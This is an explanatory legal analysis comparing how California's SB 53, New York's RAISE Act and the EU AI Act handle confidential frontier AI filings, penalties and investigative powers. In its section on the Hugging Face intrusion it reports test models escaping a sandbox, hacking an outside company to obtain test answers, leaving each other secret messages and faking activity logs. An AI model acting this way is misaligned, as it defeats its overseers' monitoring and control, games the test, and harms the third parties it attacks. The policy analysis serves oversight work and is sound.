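# Enforcement Powers and Penalties Behind Confidential Frontier AI Reports in California, New York and the EU

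## What developers file in confidence, and who receives it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build. California, New York and the European Union each legally require the developers of these models to assess the gravest risks and document how they manage them. Developers publish some of this material on their websites and send some only to a public authority, under rules that shield it from general publication. These confidential filings include incident reports and summaries of the risks a developer found while using its own models internally.

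When a confidential filing reveals a problem, officials may be able to ask more questions, seek a fine or order restrictions on the model, depending largely on the jurisdiction. In California and New York, each state has one office that receives the filings, and the state Attorney General brings the lawsuits. In the EU, the European Commission both receives the filings and imposes the fines.

### Scope and dates

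The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large ones must also send in summaries about internal use and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law has no grace period for enforcement, so the Attorney General has been able to sue since it took effect.

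*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, describes a design in which companies devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. New York has copied much of this design.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research on AI. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the act does not cover companies that only build products on another firm's model.

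The bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), it would have forbidden developers to release a model that they themselves found to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. It also covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Developers would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, who could also have read their unredacted safety protocols.

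Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, but only after agreeing with lawmakers on a replacement. She complained in her memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In this New York procedure, called a chapter amendment, the governor signs the bill as it stands and the legislature then passes a second bill with the agreed changes. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

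The amendment dropped the ban on unsafe releases, excluded distilled models, added the revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also moved the filings from the Attorney General to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). It kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and required large developers to register with the state and pay for their own supervision. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the core transparency requirements "largely intact". That is fair for the published documents but understates the other changes, since S. 8828 repeals the whole article and replaces it.

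The start date also changed. The old text was due to apply from the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026 by a simple count from 19 December. So the tougher version seems to have been formally in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and under Article 51 a model is presumed to belong in that category once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue floor, and it applies equally to providers outside Europe that put such a model on the EU market. The duties began on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the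 AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### The filings

California and New York use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if any of these results in death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass. The statutes limit catastrophic risks to single events in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that event, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological,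 radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

An incident must involve actual harm unless a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

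Under California's SB 53, a model that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody can fall outside the reporting duty. Lawmakers chose this limit when they amended the bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists, among the changes, a narrowing of some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm". Within a year of the law taking effect, Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations that include wider incident reporting, but they are not law.

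The reports that are filed can contain little detail. The form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

The other state filing covers internal use, meaning the developer's own use of a model inside the company. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such use, but they keep the assessment itself. Summaries are due every three months by default. In California a developer can switch to another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, whereas in New York the DFS office has to agree to the change. California's recipient is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which runs a portal for both kinds of filing. Members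 of the public can also use the portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

EU providers file fuller documents. Every provider of a general-purpose model, apart from some open-source ones, must draw up technical documentation on how it built and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, a voluntary Code of Practice gives more detailed requirements, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signatories give the AI Office a safety and security framework, similar to the American frontier AI framework, and a report on the risk assessments and safeguards for each model. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents whether or not they signed the Code. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay", and the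 Code sets deadlines in days that depend on the harm.

| Confidential filing | Recipient | Deadline | Provision that shields it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident report | OES | 15 days after discovery | Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13(f) |
| California: summary of internal-use risk assessments | OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Section 22757.13(f) |
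| New York: critical safety incident report | DFS office | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | General Business Law, section 1422(6) |
| New York: summary of internal-use risk assessments | DFS office | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Section 1422(6) |
| EU: technical documentation | AI Office; national authorities | On request | AI Act, Article 78 |
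| EU: safety and security framework | AI Office | Under the Code, five business days after the provider confirms it | Article 78 |
| EU: model report | AI Office | Under the Code, by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases | Article 78 |
| EU: serious incident report | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Article 78 |

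Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if nobody is hurt. The American definition tends not to cover such breaches.

In California and New York, a frontier developer that discovers an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. According to Wiley, a developer that has done so in New York must still send its report to the DFS office within 72 hours.

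Both state offices may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as an acceptable substitute for their own, which could also change who receives the reports. In New York, a developer that follows the federal rule instead must send the DFS office copies of its federal reports. SB 53 does not require this, so a California filing could go to a federal agency and never reach OES.

New York's public-records exemption appears to contain a drafting error. Section 1422(6) exempts the internal-use reports that developers make under section 1421, but the duty to make those reports is in section 1422. The error is probably harmless, because section 1422 separately requires a channel for submitting the summaries confidentially.

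Starting in 2027, OES will release an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The DFS office will do the same starting in 2028. Each report goes to that state's governor and legislature.

### Redaction

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let developers redact parts of the frontier AI framework they publish and of the transparency report they must post with each new model. Under both laws, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

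Neither statute requires developers to get official approval before redacting or to send the state the full text. An OES analyst checking a filing against the developer's framework starts from the same redacted copy as the public. The RAISE Act's first version gave New York's Attorney General access to the full text, but the amendment removed that access. The DFS office could restore some of it by rule, since S. 8828 lets it consider requiring developers to transmit their frameworks and to supply more information after an incident. DWT observes that OES has no rulemaking power that broad.

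In the EU, by contrast, signatories of the Code give the AI Office their unredacted framework, and model reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. They publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They keep their records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

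### Who reads and who sues

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General, not OES, can sue for a civil penalty, whether a developer fails to file a report or breaches its own framework. OES may share incident reports with other state agencies, the Governor, the Legislature or the federal government. The clause that permits this does not cover the internal-use summaries, and OES must limit access to those to staff with "a specific need to know". Read literally, the clause gives an OES analyst who finds an alarming summary no express authority to show it to the Attorney General. That may be a drafting oversight, but it affects the filing most likely to contain an early warning.

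The Attorney General has one confidential source that bypasses OES. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the Attorney General, and it exempts their reports from public-records requests. For these employees, the definition of an incident is slightly wider, because theft of model weights counts if it damages property, even if no one is injured. The RAISE Act has no equivalent.

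New York's office has a clearer route for passing reports to the enforcer. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other public bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Both the office and the Attorney General's enforcement unit are new. Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office, known as DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), she was still hiring for it.

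DIGIT itself can penalize only registration failures. Under the clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, it can levy a modest daily penalty, after notice and a hearing, on a large developer that fails to register or does not correct false details. Registration is more open than the safety filings because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed.

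In the EU, the Commission's AI Office reads the model reports and incident reports, and can demand more information or access to the model. The Commission also decides on fines, so it doesn't need to hand the reports over to a separate enforcer. It describes compliance dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its enforcement powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

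## Which failures the three laws punish

An official who reads an alarming filing can seek a penalty only if the developer has broken a rule. In California and New York, the rules mostly require developers to disclose information and keep their own promises. The EU also requires them to reduce the danger, so it can punish conduct that is lawful in California.

### California's four failures

One sentence in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the acts for which the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty, a sum that a court orders a company to pay the state without a criminal conviction. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

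- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that SB 53 requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement of a kind that SB 53 bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident; or
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

SB 53 sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, even if they ignore the duties they share with large ones.

A developer can break SB 53 by publishing an incomplete document, since the document has to be "compliant". A framework, for example, must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the risks of using models internally. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety, so a developer that honestly described a weak approach to all ten would seem to have complied.

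The internal-use summaries have a similar weakness, since a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to send. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that such laws reward companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously. The framework closes part of this gap because the developer must describe in it how it assesses internal-use risk, and then follow that description.

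The ban on false statements covers any "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so a false summary sent to OES in confidence would seem to count.

An exception protects statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely calls a model safe without checking test results that show otherwise, the statement may be honest but is hardly reasonable. A careful statement that later tests disprove is protected. The exception doesn't cover the other three failures, so good faith is no defense for a late incident report or a broken framework commitment.

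A developer is liable if it doesn't report an incident "as required", which covers late reports as well as missing ones. If OES has accepted a federal reporting rule as a substitute and a developer chooses to follow it, the developer violates SB 53 by breaking the federal rule.

SB 53 comes closest to regulating how developers behave by requiring them to comply with their own frameworks. However, a developer can rewrite its framework without anyone's approval. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute does not settle which version binds the developer in the meantime.

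Companies rewrite their safety policies fairly often. In August 2026, OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its Astra model had neared the policy's "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. The company was adding monitoring that took about 20% more computing power, so this revision seems to have made the rules stricter. SB 53 would also have allowed a revision that loosened them.

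Separately, an employee who works on critical safety risks can sue a developer that retaliates against them for a protected report, and a court can order the developer to stop while the case continues.

### New York's two enforcers

The final RAISE Act gives New York's Attorney General nearly the same list. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026), large developers are liable if they fail to meet the transparency requirements, report an incident or comply with their frameworks. They are also liable for false or misleading statements about how they implement or follow those frameworks. As in California, the smaller developers have duties but face no penalty.

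Davis Polk's lawyers found that New York's RAISE Act bans false statements about catastrophic risk itself but has no clause to enforce that ban, a gap California's law does not have. If a large developer announced that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, knowing this was untrue, California's Attorney General could sue over the announcement alone. New York's would have to show that the developer also misdescribed its compliance with its framework or committed one of the other listed failures.

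The DFS office's own penalties are for administrative failures. Besides the registration failures, it can penalize a large developer for not paying its share of the office's costs. However, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the registration form among the documents whose absence lets the Attorney General sue, so both the office and the Attorney General may be able to act on a missing form.

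The office can also indirectly expand the list of failures the Attorney General can sue over by making rules. A developer that ignored a rule requiring extra reports would probably have failed to file a required document, and the Attorney General could then sue.

### The EU's broader offense

The AI Act takes a different approach. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of any general-purpose AI model that "intentionally or negligently":

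- infringes a relevant provision of the Act;
- ignores a request for documents or information, or supplies information that is incorrect, incomplete or misleading;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as adding a safeguard; or
- refuses the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate.

The EU AI Act's catch-all for infringements makes its list of punishable failures much broader than those in the California and New York laws. The catch-all covers missing documentation, unreported serious incidents and, for models with systemic risk, poor safety work.

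The other three items cover obstruction. A provider can be fined for denying the Commission access or giving it misleading or incomplete answers, even if its model is safe. In California, by contrast, an omission is punishable only if it makes a statement materially misleading or leaves a required document incomplete.

The Commission can fine a provider only for breaking the AI Act intentionally or negligently, whereas the American statutes have no such general requirement. The difference may be small in practice, because a company with a compliance department will struggle to argue that it was not negligent in missing a published deadline.

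Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, whether they arise from developing, selling or using the model. Neither state imposes this duty. The Act does not define how much mitigation is enough. The Code of Practice fills in much of the detail, and providers can rely on it to show that they comply.

### Does a truthful warning break the law?

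In California and New York, a developer does not break the law by building a dangerous model or by truthfully reporting it. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but those findings state the law's purpose and create no duty that the Attorney General can enforce.

Lawmakers in both states had considered going further. New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models from its final law. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports.

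A truthful filing can still reveal that the developer broke a rule, most obviously by departing from its framework. A summary might also disclose a capability that the developer had publicly denied, or one that its assessments had found but its transparency report omitted. It might describe an event that the developer should have reported months earlier.

A hypothetical filing shows how much liability depends on the developer's own promises. A large developer sells a model in California, New York and the EU. While using the model internally, its engineers find that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. They also find that they ran it for three weeks without the monitoring software meant to catch such behavior. Nobody is hurt and the model deceives no one. The developer discloses both facts, accurately and on time, in its summaries to OES and the DFS office,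 and gives the AI Office the same account in an updated model report.

| Facts behind the filing | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, but the monitoring was on after all and every promised safeguard was in place | No violation | No violation | Fine possible only if the safeguards were too weak for the risk and the provider was at least negligent |
| Monitoring off, although the framework promised it | Attorney General can sue | Attorney General can sue | Fine possible for failing to mitigate the risk |
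| Monitoring off, and the framework never mentioned it | No violation | No violation | Fine possible for failing to mitigate the risk |
| Monitoring off, while the developer's website claimed that it was always on | Attorney General can sue, unless the claim was reasonable and in good faith | Attorney General can sue if the claim concerned the framework | No general offense of misleading the public; fine possible if the provider repeats the claim in answer to a Commission request |

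The American design looks weakest in the third row. Two developers could commit the same lapse, and only the one that had promised more would be liable. That gives companies a reason to promise little, although a thin framework may embarrass them publicly.

The EU result is less certain than it may appear in the table. The Commission would have to show that three weeks without monitoring left a systemic risk inadequately controlled, and a provider could argue that its other safeguards were enough. The Commission's case would be harder still if the provider had never put the model on the EU market, because the Act's duties fall on providers that do.

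Under the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, relying both times on documents that OpenAI had published.

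The first accusation came in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI might have violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over extra measures that OpenAI's framework required for models with enough autonomy. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Critics said OpenAI was relying on the framework's criteria being ambiguous. Fortune also reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have cleared up unclear rules before the release.

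If a court accepted ambiguity as a defense, a vaguely worded framework would be safer for a developer than a precise one.

The September allegation is more straightforward. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirement. The framework committed the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier had its own safeguards.

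The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. The documents OpenAI published with the models have no sections on the four categories. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the risk that had just made headlines when OpenAI's test models escaped.

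OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices fit particular regulations. On that view, the May document adds no separate steps.

This defense looks difficult. If the May document is the framework that SB 53 requires, the commitment to assign tiers is binding, whatever the Preparedness Framework covers. Even if OpenAI could show that it had assigned the tiers privately, its published reports would be incomplete, because a large developer's transparency report must summarize the assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI's better argument may be that the Preparedness Framework is the legally relevant document, which a court would have to decide.

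Neither the Attorney General nor OES appears to have said publicly whether the Midas Project is right. Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI in November, but over the July hack of another company, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

The hack happened during a test of how well two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get the test's answers.

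A state Assembly hearing on 10 August took up the intrusion. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), includes testimony from Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at OES. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked him whether the SB 53 portal had received any reports. He gave no number but said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which words in the definition decided this.

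Most of SB 53's definition clearly does not cover these events. They fit the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the harm had to reach 50 people or a billion dollars, but that threshold applies to the separate category for catastrophic risks that have come to pass. A single injury would have made the loss of control reportable. The agents also did not steal OpenAI's model weights.

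The remaining category, deception, requires no injury. Under it, the intrusion would have been reportable only if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, did so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and thereby demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided evidence in late August. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is hard to describe as anything but deceiving the developer.

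The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading.

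So the state's position probably depends on the words "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, because the financial harm was limited and far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They add that almost any gain in capability raises risk somewhat. On the other hand, SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a route to catastrophe, and here a group of agents carried one out against a real company while falsifying their logs.

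Snow's finding is therefore sound on loss of control but debatable on deception, and he gave it before METR published its evidence. OES appears to have held its position afterward. A spokesperson told Mission Local in September that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but does not address the deception category. The finding did not protect OpenAI from the Attorney General, who subpoenaed the company over its security practices before filing the November suit (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

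The EU's definition would catch more such events, though not obviously all of them. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
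- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU sets no minimum number of victims and no billion-dollar floor for harm to property. A hack that only exposes data would count only if it qualified as serious property harm or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The Code of Practice is clearer because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act, but that similar future events may not be. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the AI Office. Snow told the hearing that officials in California learned of the OpenAI incident, and of similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, because the companies chose to make them public.

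### Attempts to widen California's definition

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

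OpenAI's definition would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion because it depends on what the conduct could do and does not require an injury. But it would not cover a model that deceived its developer or escaped its controls without threatening an outside organization's data.

Some of the criticism concerned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the added costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. The objection about costs would be weaker if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, as most of SB 53's heavier duties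 already do.

Arnold and Llerena propose a wider change that would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures. Agencies would write the details by rule and have investigative powers to get facts that a short report leaves out. In November, Ziosi and colleagues likewise urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

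OpenAI's amendments have not become law. The closest official response is Newsom's November recommendation to widen incident reporting. His office had earlier defended SB 53 to Mission Local as a law designed to be updated as threats change.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and OES has no general power to rewrite that definition by regulation. Updating the definition of a frontier model could still help slightly. An Anthropic witness told the August hearing that one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model, so those events might have fallen outside SB 53 even with a broader definition of an incident.

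## How enforcers turn a filing into evidence

The hypothetical developer that ran its model for three weeks without monitoring disclosed the lapse in a summary. To win a case, an enforcer would also need the monitoring logs, the full risk assessment, the version of the framework that applied at the time and probably testimony from the engineers. The summary gives officials a reason to ask for this evidence, provided that someone with the power to ask reads it.

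In California and New York, the office that receives the filing has little power to demand more information, while the Attorney General has much more power to do so. The European Commission reads the filings, can demand the documents behind them and can test the model.

### From OES to California's Attorney General

SB 53 requires OES to review the incident reports that developers send. For the internal-use summaries, it only requires OES to set up a confidential channel and restrict access. OES could apparently store the hypothetical developer's summary without reading it and still comply with the law.

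OES may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", among other recipients, under a clause reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Those agencies should include the Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs. But OES has no duty to send anything, no deadline, and no test for which reports are serious enough to send. The clause requires only that OES "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security before sending a report.

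Oddly, the clause also allows the Attorney General to pass on incident reports, although developers do not send him any. The drafters may have assumed that OES would routinely share the reports with him, or the wording may be left over from a 2025 draft. According to the California State Assembly committee analysis, that draft would have had the Attorney General publish the annual summary of incidents. OES now publishes it.

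Once he has a lead, the Attorney General can use an investigative power much older than SB 53. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11180* lets the head of each state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181*, the Attorney General can inspect and copy records, put written questions to a company, and issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, objects or testimony. He can also share what he finds with prosecutors in other states and the federal government, if they agree to keep it confidential as the code requires. Evidence could reach New York's Attorney General that way.

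The leading case on this power arose from an investigation by California's Attorney General into whether concrete block manufacturers were violating competition law. In December 1960, his deputy subpoenaed about fifteen months of documents from a company called Rocklite. Rocklite ignored the subpoena and two court orders that followed. A judge fined it $500 for contempt and ordered four of its officers jailed until it produced the papers.

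In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court annulled a contempt order because the state had delivered its papers to a sales manager and an office manager without a notice required for serving a corporation. But the court agreed with the Attorney General that he could subpoena evidence before filing charges or opening a formal hearing. Drawing on a federal case, it compared this power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law.

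The court set loose limits. The department must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand cannot be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A corporation cannot withhold its records by claiming a right against self-incrimination, but it can make the state go to court for an order and then argue about relevance or, like Rocklite, about procedure. The Rocklite ruling came more than eight months after the subpoena, which is a long time if an AI model under investigation is still running.

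Applied to SB 53, the case gives the Attorney General a way around the gap in OES's authority to share internal-use summaries. The limits on sharing apply to OES, and the public-records exemption stops the public from requesting the filings from the state. Neither prevents the Attorney General from demanding the same material from the developer. He doesn't need to see a summary first, because he knows that SB 53 requires large developers to file them on a schedule. He could ask each company for its full assessments, the unredacted framework it must keep for five years, and the records that show whether it did what the framework promised.

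The Attorney General can get the results of a developer's tests, and might argue that model weights are stored data he can subpoena. But section 11181 has no provision for making a company provide a working model or run new tests for investigators. He would probably have to hire experts to interpret evidence the developer had generated.

SB 53 adds no inspection or audit powers, so it does not let OES require a developer to answer follow-up questions, open its systems or hire an auditor. OES's director might also claim the general investigative power, which belongs to the head of "each department". A developer could reasonably object that OES is an office under the Governor rather than a department, and that SB 53 gives it no investigative role.

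The same committee analysis describes amendments that would have required third-party assessments, as the Governor's working group on frontier AI had advised. The final law only requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to summarize in each transparency report how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors stricter AI rules, argues that SB 53 therefore provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and to reach only fairly egregious cases. The first year supports this prediction. The Midas Project worked from documents OpenAI had published, and the state learned of the Hugging Face intrusion because the companies made it public.

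But the group's criticism applies more strongly to how California has used its powers than to the powers themselves. Under *Brovelli*, the Attorney General could send every large developer the same routine demand once a year, without suspecting any of them of a violation. SB 53 doesn't require him to, and he would need staff who could understand the replies.

### New York's route and the limits of the DFS office

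New York's transfer clause is broader than California's because it also covers internal-use summaries. The New York State Senate's S. 8828 lists reasons to share, including the severity of an incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies, while California's law emphasizes caution. The office "may consider" trade secrets and security but doesn't have to. Its duty to consider sending reports to the Attorney General applies only "as appropriate" and has no deadline.

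The wording also allows transfers out of state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share the reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

For the hypothetical developer, the New York route would work better than the Californian one. An official at the DFS office who read about the missing monitoring could lawfully send the summary to the Attorney General that day. The summary would be especially useful to the Attorney General if it contradicted something the developer had published. The penalty clause in S. 8828 covers any statement that breaks the act's ban on false or misleading statements, so it seems she could seek a penalty for a false claim about catastrophic risk itself, despite Davis Polk's reading.

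The DFS office has less power to investigate on its own. The act does not give it subpoena or inspection powers. Each large developer must name three contacts for inquiries from the state, but no clause requires those contacts to answer. The registration form may be a better tool, because it must include "all the information required by the office" and developers must renew it every two years or after a material change. The office could add questions to the form, but a form about ownership and addresses is an awkward way to investigate a safety lapse.

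The office's strongest option is to use its rulemaking power, for example to require a developer to follow its short incident report with a full account of the causes. The office does not appear to have proposed any such rules by early December 2026, less than a month before the act takes effect. The Department of Financial Services also subpoenas companies in its banking and insurance work, but whether it could use those powers against an AI developer is untested.

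New York's Attorney General doesn't have this problem, because section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law authorizes her to issue subpoenas and gather proof before she sues. The RAISE Act lets her sue but contains no tools for investigating beforehand. Section 63(12), the basis of many of New York's large business fraud cases, applies to "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" and to persistent fraud or illegality in business.

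The word "repeated" could matter because a single late incident report may be illegal without being repeated. However, the section also counts conduct as repeated if it affects more than one person, as a misleading public statement usually would. Three weeks without promised monitoring might qualify as persistent. In a RAISE Act suit, the Attorney General could instead use the ordinary exchange of evidence between the parties, but only after committing to the case.

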